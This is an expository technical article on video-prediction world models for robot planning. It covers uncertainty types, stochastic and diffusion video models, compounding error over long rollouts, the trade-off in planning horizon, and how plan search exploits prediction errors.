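A forecast can be uncertain because the inputs do not determine the outcome (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model has not learned enough (epistemic uncertainty). Babaeizadeh and colleagues describe a robot pushing a toy whose unknown weight affects how it moves, which fits the first kind. More training videos would not reveal this particular toy's weight from its picture, but a different input, such as a force sensor or a short test push, might.

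An experiment by Ebert and colleagues illustrates the second kind. They trained the same model on 5%, 30% and 100% of 44,000 recorded arm movements and compared the predictions by eye, without running the robot. With 5% of the data, the arm passed through objects in the predicted video. With 30%, the objects moved, but the position map was much more smeared than with the full set.

At 5%, the model was at its worst, but the map did not smear and stayed on the object's starting position. The map would give a planner no sign of uncertainty. The spread of a single model's forecast can reflect uncertainty that the model has learned to predict, but it doesn't reliably measure what the model has failed to learn.

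### Drawing one sharp future at a time

Around 2017, researchers began to sample possible futures instead of predicting a single blurred one. Babaeizadeh and colleagues' model, SV2P, takes an extra input $z$, a set of random numbers that stands for whatever the input frames do not show. Each draw of $z$ gives a different video. During training, a second network takes the whole video as input, including the future frames, and produces a $z$ that helps the predictor predict that video accurately. At test time the future frames are not available, so the model draws $z$ at random.

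This only works if the $z$ values from training resemble the random draws, so the training loss includes a penalty for the difference. In Denton and Fergus's version, called SVG, the loss for one frame is, up to constants,

$$\lVert \hat I_t - I_t \rVert^2 + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_t \mid I_{1:t}) \,\Vert\, p(z_t \mid I_{1:t-1})\big)$$

Here $q$ is the distribution of $z$ given frame $t$, $p$ is the distribution given only the earlier frames, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two differ.

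In the cup example, $z$ only has to encode one fact, left or right. This removes the squared error of 0.5 but adds a divergence of $\ln 2$, or 0.69. At $\beta$ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.07, so using $z$ lowers the total loss. At $\beta$ = 2, the penalty is 1.4, so the loss is lower when the model ignores $z$ and draws two faint cups. Babaeizadeh and colleagues often saw their model ignore $z$ under ordinary training. They solved this by training in three phases, with the penalty switched off at first and then raised slowly.

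"Stochastic Variational Video Prediction" tested its model, SV2P, on short videos in which a shape moves in one of eight directions. Given only the first frame, an older model drew the average of all eight futures. SV2P drew the shape moving in one direction, though some of its samples still mixed more than one future.

Denton and Fergus used videos of digits that bounce off the walls of the frame at random speeds and angles. The predictions of a model without $z$ stayed sharp until a digit hit a wall, then blurred, while SVG's samples stayed sharp. SVG also learned to predict when $z$ would matter. Over 100 steps, the spread of $p$ rose when a digit hit a wall.

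How often a model draws $z$ affects which kinds of uncertainty it can represent. A single draw suits a toy's weight, which stays the same for the whole video, but a series of bounces needs a new draw for each bounce. Babaeizadeh and colleagues tried both approaches and found that a single draw worked better for videos of people, who mostly kept doing the same thing. Repeated draws generally gave better predictions beyond the length of the training videos, although not on every dataset.

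Adversarial training also produces sharp images. A second network learns to distinguish generated videos from real ones, and the predictor learns to make videos that the second network classifies as real. The second network can easily detect two half-bright cups as fake, because no real video contains them. But it can't detect a predictor that always draws the cup on the left, so adversarial training doesn't force the predictor to cover both outcomes. *Stochastic Adversarial Video Prediction* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) combined adversarial training with random inputs. The combined model's videos looked more realistic to human raters and covered the possible futures better.

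A sharp sample can still be wrong, and its squared error is higher on average than the blur's. If the cup is equally likely to go left or right and the model picks one at random, it is wrong half the time, and its average squared error is 1, compared with 0.5 for the blur. In general, a random draw from the correct distribution has twice the expected squared error of the distribution's average, which lowers PSNR by about 3 decibels.

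Researchers therefore often scored these models by drawing 100 videos and keeping the one closest to the real future. For robot videos without actions, Babaeizadeh and colleagues found that the best of three draws was enough, on average, to beat the older model. That shows the real future is among the likely draws. But a planner cannot choose the best draw, because it has to act before the real future happens. It can average a plan's score over several draws, but this requires more rollouts. With ten draws per plan, Finn and Levine's first search would need 1,600 rollouts instead of 160.

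Denton and Fergus used SVG to predict 100 steps of robot-arm video, and the arm stayed sharp throughout. They had trained the model without the recorded actions, so it sampled the arm's movements at random. The sharpness of such a video doesn't show whether it matches what a real arm would do.

### Diffusion video models

The diffusion models that now dominate robotic video prediction also draw samples, and their images are sharper than those from SV2P or SVG. Their networks are still trained to minimize squared error, but each network call removes only part of the noise, so no single call has to determine the whole image.

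Let the cup's true position be $-1$ (left) or $+1$ (right) with equal chance, and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to get a noisy value $x$. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{position} \mid x] = \tanh(x/\sigma^2)$$

At $\sigma$ = 10 and $x$ = 3, the estimate is 0.03, close to the average of the two futures. At $\sigma$ = 1 and $x$ = 0.7, it is 0.6, closer to the right-hand future. At $\sigma$ = 0.5 and $x$ = 0.9, it is above 0.99. The first estimates are averages, but as the noise falls, the partly cleaned value favours one side, and the later estimates average only over futures consistent with it. The random noise determines which side that is, so the result is one sharp cup that may be in the wrong place.

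Averaging can return when the model turns its prediction into pixels. To save computation, most current models predict a compressed code for the video and decode it into frames. A heavily compressed code fits many slightly different videos, so a decoder that outputs a single best guess averages them. Ramanana Rahary, Bai and colleagues compared such a decoder with a diffusion decoder on robot videos at the same compression in *Rethinking Video Autoencoders for Interactive World Models* (2026). The single-guess decoder scored slightly better on PSNR, at 21.1 decibels against 20.8, but worse on Fréchet video distance (FVD), at 267 against 95 for the diffusion decoder with two decoding steps.

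FVD measures how much the overall statistics of a set of generated clips differ from those of real clips, and a lower score is better. It penalizes blur that PSNR rewards. But it does not compare each clip with what actually happened next, so a set of sharp, plausible videos can score well even when their predictions are wrong. Separate tests are needed to determine whether either score predicts how well a robot plans.

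### Collapse inside the network

Long diffusion rollouts are more likely to turn into noise or washed-out frames than to end in two faint cups. In *Mitigating Compounding Error via Video Representation Regularization* (July 2026), Chen, Zhang and Wang looked for the cause inside the network. They trained a diffusion model on 18,000 recordings of the video game Minecraft, gave it 100 real frames, and had it generate 1,100 more. The model's visual input is limited to 20 frames at a time, so after it has generated 20 frames, none of that input is real.

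At each point, they measured the effective rank of the network's hidden states, the numbers that pass between its layers. These numbers form a matrix, and its singular values measure how strongly the matrix uses each independent direction. If $p_i$ is the share of the $i$-th singular value in their total,

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

If four singular values are equal, the effective rank is 4. If one makes up 97% of their sum and the others 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

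The effective rank dropped sharply at about the frame where the predicted image broke down. Standard image-comparison scores did not consistently identify that frame. The effective rank also peaked after the model had trained on about a tenth of the data and then declined. Chen and colleagues suspect that the network learns to copy the neighbouring frame, a shortcut that needs little information. They conclude that more data does not fix compounding error. But the model went through the data only once, so more data also meant more training steps, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

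They then added a penalty, or regulariser, that pushes the hidden states to spread out over many directions. One version pushes them towards a Gaussian distribution that is equally wide in every direction, and another towards a uniform distribution. They scored one-minute videos with VBench, a set of automatic quality measures:

| Training | Aesthetic quality | Imaging quality |
|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 38.7 | 44.4 |
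| One clean frame kept as an anchor | 39.2 | 45.4 |
| Gaussian regulariser | 55.6 | 69.5 |
| Uniform regulariser | 53.8 | 72.1 |
| Effective rank raised directly | 37.1 | 37.5 |

Both regularisers helped a great deal, but directly raising the effective rank (last row) did not. If a low rank had caused the collapse, this should have helped. The low rank may instead be a symptom of something else that the two regularisers fix.

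The two VBench measures rate how the frames look but do not compare them with the real continuation. The study therefore shows that the regularisers prevent severe visual degradation in long videos, but not whether the videos stay accurate. It did not involve a robot or use the predictions for planning.

### Drift over 64 seconds

In October 2026, Ramanana Rahary and colleagues studied a setting closer to the robot's. They trained the same kind of world model on the codes from each of twelve autoencoders, networks that compress video into codes and decode it again. Seven of the autoencoders belong to their own family, CADRE. The others include Wan 2.2 and Cosmos, which come from general-purpose video generators. For the long test, each world model received 2 seconds of real video from a fixed camera over a robot's workspace, then generated 64 seconds (1,280 frames) from the recorded actions.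 The drift rates below are average slopes between 4.8 and 64 seconds, over 256 clips.

| Autoencoder | Frames per code | FVD rise per second | PSNR loss per second (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADRE, fine grid | 1 | 1.8 | 0.062 |
| CADRE, fine grid | 2 | 1.5 | 0.065 |
| CADRE, fine grid | 4 | 1.3 | 0.068 |
| CADRE, fine grid | 8 | 0.9 | 0.059 |
| CADRE, coarsest grid | 1 | 0.8 | 0.046 |
| Cosmos | 8 | 2.0 | 0.071 |
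| Wan 2.2 | 4 | 14.5 | 0.140 |

Wan 2.2 drifted fastest by far, although it started best. In a separate test at 4.8 seconds, it had the best LPIPS score of the twelve and followed the recorded actions most closely. It is also the best of them at compressing and reproducing real video. But its FVD rose by 14.5 points per second, or about 860 over the 59 seconds, compared with about 50 for the CADRE version with eight frames per code. In one example, its colours were corrupted by the 48-second mark. Its small early error did not prevent fast growth, just as a small $e$ does not when $L$ is large.

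Among the four fine-grid versions, FVD rose more slowly when each code covered more frames. This would make sense if errors enter each time the model feeds its output back in, because eight frames per code means 160 predictions instead of 1,280. But PSNR shows no such trend, and the coarsest version drifted least even though each of its codes covered only one frame. That version's FVD was already about 187 at 4.8 seconds, compared with roughly 50 for most of the fine-grid versions, so a model can drift slowly and still have been poor from the start.

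To check whether the rollouts followed the actions, Ramanana Rahary and colleagues trained another network to infer the robot's joint movements from the video. Its accuracy barely fell over 64 seconds, although individual rollouts sometimes failed late. So the arm in the video mostly kept moving as commanded while the image slowly degraded. This test does not measure whether the objects moved correctly, which a planner for pushing or grasping has to predict. All the actions came from recordings, no robot acted on the predictions, and the researchers leave the effect on planning as an open question.

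## Why is there a best planning depth?

A longer planning horizon lets a robot account for moves whose benefits come late, but it also makes the robot choose between plans using later, less accurate predictions. Success therefore tends to rise with the horizon at first and then fall. The horizon at which it peaks depends on the task and on how large prediction errors can get before they lead the robot to choose a worse plan.

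### How many steps the error bound allows

Suppose the planner compares two pushes, one that would leave the cup 4 pixels from its destination and one that would leave it 14 pixels away. If the model misplaces the cup by less than 5 pixels in both rollouts, the predicted distance is below 9 pixels for the better push and above 9 for the worse one, so the planner picks the better push. The tolerance $d$ is half the gap between the true distances, here 5 pixels.

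After $H$ steps, the position error is at most $e(L^H - 1)/(L - 1)$, where $e$ is the one-step error and $L$ the largest factor by which a step can stretch an existing error. Requiring this to stay within $d$ and solving for $H$ gives

$$H \le \frac{\ln\left(1 + d(L-1)/e\right)}{\ln L}$$

With $d$ = 5 pixels, $e$ = 0.5 and $L$ = 1.2, that is about 6 steps. At $L$ = 1 the formula becomes $H \le d/e$, which gives 10. At $L$ = 0.8 the error never reaches 5 pixels, so the bound sets no limit. The table shows how much depth a more accurate model adds, in whole steps, for a tolerance of 5 pixels:

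| One-step error (pixels) | L = 1 | L = 1.1 | L = 1.2 | L = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| 0.125 | 40 | 16 | 12 | 7 |

The depth also depends on how similar the plans are. When two pushes end only 2 pixels apart, the tolerance for telling them apart is 1 pixel, and with $e$ = 0.5 and $L$ = 1.2 the guarantee covers only one step. A model too inaccurate to fine-tune a push ten steps ahead may still be accurate enough to choose which side of the cup to push from.

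These figures are the number of steps for which the ranking is guaranteed to be right, even in the worst case. It can stay right for much longer, because real errors usually grow more slowly than the bound and because the predictions for different plans can be off by the same amount. For example, suppose the destination is at pixel 30 on a line and the two pushes really end at pixels 26 and 16. A model that overestimates friction might predict that the cup stops 8 pixels too early both times, at 18 and 8. Both errors exceed the tolerance, but the better push still ranks first.

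Shared errors can still change which plan looks better. If the model predicts the cup 12 pixels too far along in both cases, the predicted positions are 38 and 28, and the worse push looks better because its predicted position is closer to the destination. Errors are also less likely to be shared when one plan touches the cup and the other misses it.

*HaM-World* (2026), a study of planning for simulated robots, states the general rule that if no predicted score is off by more than $\varepsilon$, the chosen plan is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best candidate. The worst case occurs when the chosen plan's predicted score is $\varepsilon$ too high and the best candidate's is $\varepsilon$ too low.

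The study also found that a learned model ranked plans better than chance but far from reliably. In each of 600 scenarios, the model scored 64 candidate action sequences, and the simulator then gave their true scores. The model's top choice was the true best in 33% of scenarios, compared with 1.6% for a random guess, and the correlation between predicted and true ranks was 0.42.

### The cost of a short horizon

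A planner with a very short horizon makes few prediction errors but can miss the right plan, as when the gripper has to move around the cup before it can push. In *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026) plot a successful trajectory in which the distance to the goal rises before it falls. If the horizon ends during the rise, the planner scores standing still above the correct plan.

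Looking further ahead also makes good plans easier to tell from bad ones. Suppose the gripper needs 6 steps to get around the cup and then pushes it 2 pixels closer to the destination on each step. With a horizon of 6 or less, the correct plan has not yet moved the cup. With a longer horizon $H$, it beats standing still by $2(H-6)$ pixels, so the tolerance is half that gap, or $H - 6$. The horizon has to be long enough for this tolerance to exceed the prediction error, but short enough that the error has not grown past it again.

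At $L$ = 1.2 and a one-step error of 0.05 pixels, the bound guarantees the right choice for horizons from 7 to 23 steps. At 0.1 pixels the range shrinks to 8 to 17, and at 0.25 no horizon has the guarantee. At $L$ = 1 and 0.5 pixels, every horizon above 12 has it, because the gap between the plans grows faster than the error. The example is pessimistic because it assumes the full error even while the gripper moves through empty air and the cup stands still. It still shows that the best depth can differ from the depth at which predictions are most accurate, and that some combinations of task and model have no safe depth.

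Some planners reduce the need for a long horizon with a learned value function, which estimates the reward still to come after the plan ends. The planner then maximises

$$\hat r_1 + \gamma\,\hat r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1}\,\hat r_H + \gamma^H\,\hat V(\hat x_H)$$

where $\hat r_k$ is the predicted reward at step $k$, $\hat V$ is the learned value and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, is a discount that makes later rewards count less. If $\hat V$ were exact, a horizon of one step would be enough. In practice it has errors of its own, and the planner evaluates it at a predicted state. But it can make the detour visible to a planner whose rollout ends halfway around the cup, so a planner with a good value function should have a shorter best horizon than one without.

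### The trade-off in theory

Theorists usually measure a model's error by its effect on total reward. The basic result is the simulation lemma, from *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* by Kearns and Singh (2002). Suppose a task gives a reward between 0 and 1 on every step, and for every state and action, the model's distribution over next states is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event.

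One can then pair each simulated run with a real run so that they separate with probability at most $\varepsilon$ on each step. By step $h$ they have separated with probability at most $h\varepsilon$. After that, the predicted reward can be wrong by at most 1 per step, so the error in the total is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + 2 + \dots + H) = \frac{\varepsilon H(H+1)}{2}$$

At $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, the error is 0.55 out of a possible 10 for a 10-step plan, and 50.5 out of a possible 100 for a 100-step plan. It grows with the square of the horizon instead of exponentially, because the reward range limits how much each step can add to the error after a run separates.

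A serious weakness of the lemma for video prediction is that total variation, like the Kullback–Leibler divergence, ignores how far apart two outcomes are. If the model is certain that the cup will move 10.5 pixels and it actually moves 10, the total variation is 1, its maximum, so the lemma doesn't rule out a completely wrong predicted reward.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, included the cost of looking too little ahead. They varied the discount instead of cutting plans off at a fixed step. With discount $\gamma$, the rewards that matter lie within roughly $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, the effective horizon. An agent whose performance is judged over a long effective horizon $h_{\text{eval}}$ may do better by planning with a shorter $h$. For rewards between 0 and 1, their bound on the resulting loss simplifies to

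$$\text{loss} \le (h_{\text{eval}} - h) + 2h^2 s, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi|}{\delta}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and the bound holds with probability $1-\delta$. The term $h_{\text{eval}} - h$ is the loss from planning over too short a horizon, and $2h^2s$ is the loss from model error. If $s$ did not depend on the horizon, the bound would be lowest at $h = 1/(4s)$. Four times as much data would halve $s$ and double the best horizon.

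$s$ can also grow with the horizon. $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies, or rules for choosing actions, that would be optimal under some possible dynamics. Jiang and colleagues proved that this set of policies never shrinks as the horizon lengthens. Planning further ahead with little data therefore resembles fitting a complicated curve to a few points. In small, randomly generated decision problems, they found that the best effective horizon grew with the amount of data.

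The bound describes the shape of the trade-off much better than the size of the loss. With $s$ = 0.01 and $h_{\text{eval}}$ = 100, the best $h$ is 25, but the bound guarantees only that the loss is at most 87.5 out of a possible 100. Reaching $s$ = 0.01 with only ten states and two actions would take about 68,000 trials of each action in each state, if $\Pi$ contains all 1,024 policies and $\delta$ is 0.05. A robot's camera can produce far too many different images to repeat each action that often for every image.

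A third bound comes from *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019). It concerns controllers that learn from a model's rollouts, not planners that search at every step. Each rollout starts from a recorded real state and continues for $k$ steps. With $k = 0$, the new controller learns only from states that an older controller visited. Longer rollouts show it more of its own consequences, at the price of model error. The true return is at least the return estimated from these rollouts minus

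$$2 r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k \varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\varepsilon_m}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\varepsilon_\pi$ is the difference between the old and new controllers and $\varepsilon_m$ is the model's error on states that the new one visits, both in total variation.

Adding a step to a $k$-step rollout lowers the penalty only if $\varepsilon_m < \gamma^k \varepsilon_\pi$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon_\pi = 0.1$, the best rollout length is 69 steps for a model error $\varepsilon_m$ of 0.05, 11 steps for 0.09, and zero for 0.1 or more. Under a more cautious version of the bound, which does not rely on measuring the model's error under the new controller, the best length is always zero.

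This bound is even looser than that of Jiang and colleagues. For the 11-step case with rewards of at most 1, the penalty is about 1,990, although no controller can earn more than 100. Janner and colleagues used the bound to argue for short rollouts and chose the lengths by experiment, from a single step on some simulated robots to 25 on others.

### What happens when researchers vary the horizon

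Several experiments from 2026 kept a trained model fixed and changed only the planning depth. All used simulators, and the models predicted compact features instead of pixels, so the results are only indirect evidence about video prediction.

In *ProWorld*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated arm move a cube to match a goal image. They trained their model only on one-step predictions, so every planning horizon they tested was longer than the single step it was trained on. Each model step covers five simulator steps.

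| Horizon (model steps) | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator steps covered | 15 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| Success (%) | 66 | 78 | 74 | 68 | 60 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the decline after 5 steps to accumulated prediction error, but the task design could also explain it. They took each goal image from a point 25 simulator steps later in a recording, and the best horizon, 5 steps, also covers 25 simulator steps. The robot then had 50 simulator steps to reach the goal, so horizons of 15 and 20 ran past the end of the trial. Since the score gives most weight to the last predicted state, a plan that reached the goal at simulator step 90 could score well and still fail.

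The size of the effect is also uncertain. Every success rate in the table is a multiple of 2%, which is consistent with 50 trials per horizon. If so, 78% and 74% differ by two trials. Random actions succeeded 42% of the time on this task, so even the worst horizon was better than chance.

*Closed-Form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics* (Bagci, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares planning horizons using larger samples, with 640 trials for each result. Its simulated arm inserts a peg, meshes gears and threads a nut while keeping contact forces under 5 newtons. A fixed formula adjusts each chosen action to respect the force limit before the arm executes it. The latent world model uses images from a wrist-mounted depth camera and force and position readings, and a learned value function accounts for what happens after the plan ends. Bagci and colleagues trained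 the system with a horizon of 3 and also ran it at 8 and 15.

| Task | 3 steps (as trained) | 8 steps | 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg insertion | 98.1% | 94.7% | 79.7% |
| Gear meshing | 94.8% | 96.2% | 69.7% |
| Nut threading | 89.2% | 70.2% | 50.6% |

The planner makes 15 decisions per second, so the longest horizon, 15 steps, lasts one second. Gear meshing did about equally well at 3 and 8 steps, as the 1.4-point difference is within chance variation. But all three tasks lost between 18 and 39 points by 15 steps. No trial exceeded the force limit at any horizon, so the failures were not force violations.

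This is good evidence that a model can become a poor basis for planning beyond the horizon it was trained on, but weaker evidence that 3 steps is the best depth for these tasks. Bagci and colleagues trained no model at 8 or 15 steps, and they selected the saved versions of their models by performance at 3 steps. The value function also reduces the benefit of a longer plan.

*HaM-World* tested its model on four standard control tasks, using joint positions and similar measurements as input instead of images. The model trained on 8-step sequences and normally planned 6 steps ahead, again with a learned value function. The table gives the total reward, or return, at different planning horizons. The last column shows how much the squared prediction error grew between steps 10 and 20 in a separate test.

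| Task | Return at 6 steps | Best horizon | Return at best | Return at 20 steps | Growth of squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 58.9 | 12 | 63.6 | 61.7 | 2.4× |
| Running cheetah | 184.4 | 14 | 196.2 | 168.1 | 2.3× |
| Spinning an object with a finger | 254.0 | 6 | 254.0 | 36.0 | 2.7× |
| Reaching | 150.6 | 6 | 150.6 | 126.0 | 2.4× |

The best horizons for the cart and the cheetah were longer than the sequences the model trained on, so training length is not a hard limit on planning depth. But the gains were small, only slightly larger than the spread between training runs. Planning 20 steps ahead also took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long as planning 6 steps ahead.

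The finger task lost 86% of its return at 20 steps, the largest drop in any of these experiments, but its prediction error did not grow exponentially. Between steps 10 and 20, the squared error doubles if independent errors add up and quadruples if a constant bias adds up. Error growth on all four tasks fell between these values. The cart task had nearly the same error growth as the finger task, yet it still did better at 20 steps than at 6. The rate of error growth therefore cannot by itself explain the differences between tasks. The tasks must also differ in how much an error affects the choice of action, and they may differ in how difficult the search is.

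### Scenes that need the whole plan

In some scenes, a short horizon hurts performance far more than a long one. In *Receding-Horizon Pushing with Composable Object-Centric Policies*, Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot push one object at a time past fixed obstacles. A path planner first finds a route for the object. Before each push, the system checks whether the arm can perform the next $h$ pushes along that route without hitting anything. It then executes one push, observes the object again and replans.

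Yuan and colleagues tested 22 objects in six scenes. In two scenes, which they call adversarial, a route looks open but later leads the object to a place where the arm cannot push it.

| Scenes | Next push only | All pushes to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 87.2% | 82.1% |
| Cluttered | 84.3% | 73.2% |
| Adversarial | 49.8% | 73.1% |

Most of the gain came from one adversarial scene, where success rose from 30% to 69%. Checking three pushes ahead gave 48% success in that scene. Three pushes were too few to reveal the trap, so better short-range prediction would not have helped.

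The long horizon hurt in the other scenes for a different reason than compounding error in a video rollout. The look-ahead assumes that every push moves the object exactly as intended, rather than predicting the motion with a learned model, and tests only whether the arm could carry out the next push. Yuan and colleagues report that the full check rejected some physically possible routes and then found no solution. Each extra check is another chance to wrongly reject a good route. If each check did so 2% of the time, independently of the others, a look-ahead of ten pushes would reject about 18% of good routes.

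Checking whether a plan is possible may therefore work over a longer horizon than predicting its exact outcome, but it still has a downside. The best depth in this study depended on the scene, which the robot may not know in advance.

### Longer plans are also harder to search

A longer horizon increases the space of possible plans as well as the prediction error. In the cube task of Liu and colleagues, each action has five numbers and each model step contains five actions, so a plan of 5 model steps has 125 numbers and a plan of 20 has 500. At every horizon, the planner used CEM with 30 rounds of 300 candidates each. Part of the decline from 78% to 60% could have occurred because this search was too small for the longer plans.

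This can happen even when predictions are perfect. Suppose each of the $H$ actions in a plan contributes equally and independently to its score. The correlation between the first action and the score is then $1/\sqrt{H}$, because the later actions contribute the rest of the variation. CEM keeps the best tenth of the candidates. If the actions and scores are normally distributed, one round moves the average first action towards better values by about 1.0 standard deviation at $H$ = 3, but only 0.4 at $H$ = 20. The smaller improvement matters because the first action is the one the robot is about to execute. More rounds or more candidates can compensate, but they require more computation.

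The results in *HaM-World* only partly fit this explanation. Its planner also kept the number of candidates fixed. The cart had the smallest search of the four tasks, with one number per action, and was the only one that still benefited at 20 steps. But the cheetah lost only 9% with six numbers per action, while the finger lost 86% with two. A large search can also find more plans that look good only because the model is wrong about them, which makes the two causes harder to separate.

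Gradient-based planners have a related problem. They calculate how a small change in each action would change the final state, and adjust the actions to match. The effect of the first action passes through every later prediction, so it can grow by up to a factor of $L$ at each step, just as an error does. Over 20 steps at $L$ = 1.2, the final state can become about 30 times more sensitive to the first action than to the last, in which case no single step size suits both.

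Psenka and colleagues designed the GRASP planner to avoid this. It treats the intermediate states as unknowns it can adjust directly, and penalises any state that does not follow from the previous state and action. The planner can then evaluate all the steps in parallel. It also adds random noise to the states to escape poor solutions, and periodically corrects the actions with an ordinary rollout. They report up to 10% higher success than existing planners in less than half the computing time. All the planners used the same world model, so the improvement shows that search can also limit long plans.

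Experiments of this kind must define success carefully. Psenka and colleagues define the planning problem as finding actions that reach the goal under the model's own dynamics. If the model wrongly predicts that a push will bring the cup to its destination, the push counts as a solution even though the real cup would stop short. A success rate scored inside the model would therefore measure only how well the search works and could not reveal prediction error at any horizon. Executing the plans in the real environment exposes the error, but a decline in success at long horizons could then come from either prediction error or poor search. To separate the two, researchers can give the same planner the true simulator in place of the learned model.

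## How does the search for a good plan exploit prediction errors?

A planner scores many candidate plans and acts on the one with the best predicted outcome. That plan may score best because it is good or because the model overestimates how well it will turn out. Researchers call it model exploitation when a search settles on plans that look good only because the model is wrong. Average prediction error understates the harm to a planner because it counts overestimates and underestimates alike, while the search favors plans the model overestimates.

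Published error figures also usually describe the wrong actions, because researchers measure error on recorded movements, while the planner chooses its own. In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) studied 192 one-step predictions that a latent world model made for a real robot arm. They weighted the recordings so that small movements were common and found the error limit that covered 90% of cases. When they reweighted the same recordings to make large movements common, that limit covered only 55%. Recalculating the limit for the new mix brought coverage back to about 91%. But this correction needs recordings of the relevant movements, and a planner may choose some that nobody has recorded.

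### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose $N$ different pushes would all move the cup equally far towards its destination. The model's error in predicting that distance is Gaussian with standard deviation $s$, independent from push to push, and zero on average. The planner picks the push with the largest predicted progress, which here means the one with the largest error $\varepsilon_i$. On average, that error is at most

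$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \varepsilon_i\big] \le s\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

or about 2.4$s$ for 20 candidates and 3.3$s$ for 200. To derive this, take any positive number $t$. The exponential of the largest error cannot exceed the sum of the exponentials of all the errors, so

$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[\max_i \varepsilon_i]} \le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t \max_i \varepsilon_i}\big] \le \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\varepsilon_i}\big] = N e^{t^2s^2/2}$$

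Taking logarithms and setting $t$ to its best value, $\sqrt{2\ln N}/s$, gives the bound. The actual averages are a little lower, at 1.87$s$ for 20 candidates and 2.75$s$ for 200.

Since $s$ grows along a rollout, longer plans and wider searches reinforce each other. With independent errors of 0.5 pixels per step and $L$ = 1, the chosen push looks better than it is by this many pixels:

| Plan length | s (pixels) | Best of 20 | Best of 200 |
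|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 20 steps | 2.2 | 4.2 | 6.1 |

Planning further ahead is more dangerous than comparing more candidate plans. Increasing the number of candidates from 200 to 2,000 raises the bound only from 3.3$s$ to 3.9$s$. But at $L$ = 1.2, the error $s$ reaches 4.6 pixels after 10 steps, which makes the best of 200 candidates look about 13 pixels better than it is.

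Real candidates differ in quality, which makes the bias smaller. Let their true progress vary with standard deviation $\tau$, and let $\kappa_N$ be the average maximum of $N$ standard Gaussian draws (1.87 for 20, 2.75 for 200). The chosen plan then beats the average candidate by

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}}\,\kappa_N \quad\text{in truth, and its score adds a further}\quad \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}}\,\kappa_N$$

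that is pure error. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which is about language models, derives the same split for any choice among noisy measurements. With $\tau$ = 4 pixels and $s$ = 3, the best of 20 really gains 6.0 pixels and looks 3.4 better than that. The best of 200 really gains 8.8 and looks 4.9 better. So in this simple case the wider search still finds a better plan, even though the plan disappoints by more.

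*SAFER* (2026), a study of planning for self-driving cars, notes that even a model with no bias on any candidate plan will, on average, overestimate the plan it selects by at least the expected regret (how much worse the selected plan is than the best one available). The selected plan scores at least as high as the best plan, whose score is right on average. Any shortfall in the selected plan's true value must therefore appear as overestimation.

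### Where the simple picture fails

Similar plans have similar errors. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the shared part shifts all the scores equally, so it doesn't affect which plan is chosen. The bias is then multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, which halves it at $\rho = 0.75$. The candidates in one round of CEM are often close to each other, so 200 of them may behave like far fewer independent ones.

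But CEM also runs several rounds, and each round samples near the previous winners. If those plans won partly because the model overestimated them, the next round samples where the model makes that error and can find plans it overestimates even more. The search follows these errors much as it would follow real improvements. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) points out that drawing more videos per plan reduces the variance of the plan's estimated value but not its bias.

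Errors also differ in size between candidates, so a wider search can lead to a worse choice. Suppose half the candidates are ordinary pushes, with an $s$ of 1 pixel, and half are unusual pushes, which actually perform 4 pixels worse and have an $s$ of 3 pixels. With 10 of each, the best-looking ordinary push appears 1.5 pixels better than an average ordinary push, and the best-looking unusual push appears only 0.6 pixels better, so the planner usually picks an ordinary push. With 100 of each, these advantages grow to 2.5 pixels for the ordinary push and 3.5 for the unusual one, so the planner usually picks an unusual push, even though it is actually 4 pixels worse.

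### When more search gives worse plans

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) looked for this effect in latent world models released by other researchers. They ran CEM for 30 rounds of 300 candidates and executed the current plan in the simulator after every round. In a task called Wall, where an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds. It then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling.

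They also measured how much of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates also appeared in their true costs. The share was 85% at round 10 and 44% at round 20, so by round 20 more than half of the difference CEM was selecting on was model error. This would make sense if the remaining candidates had become so similar that their true quality hardly differed.

Wall is an extreme case with an unusual cause. In its training data, each unit of action moved the agent two units in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates and underestimated how far an action moves the agent, and the search exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. After Tian and colleagues trained the model further on corrected positions, CEM succeeded 82% of the time.

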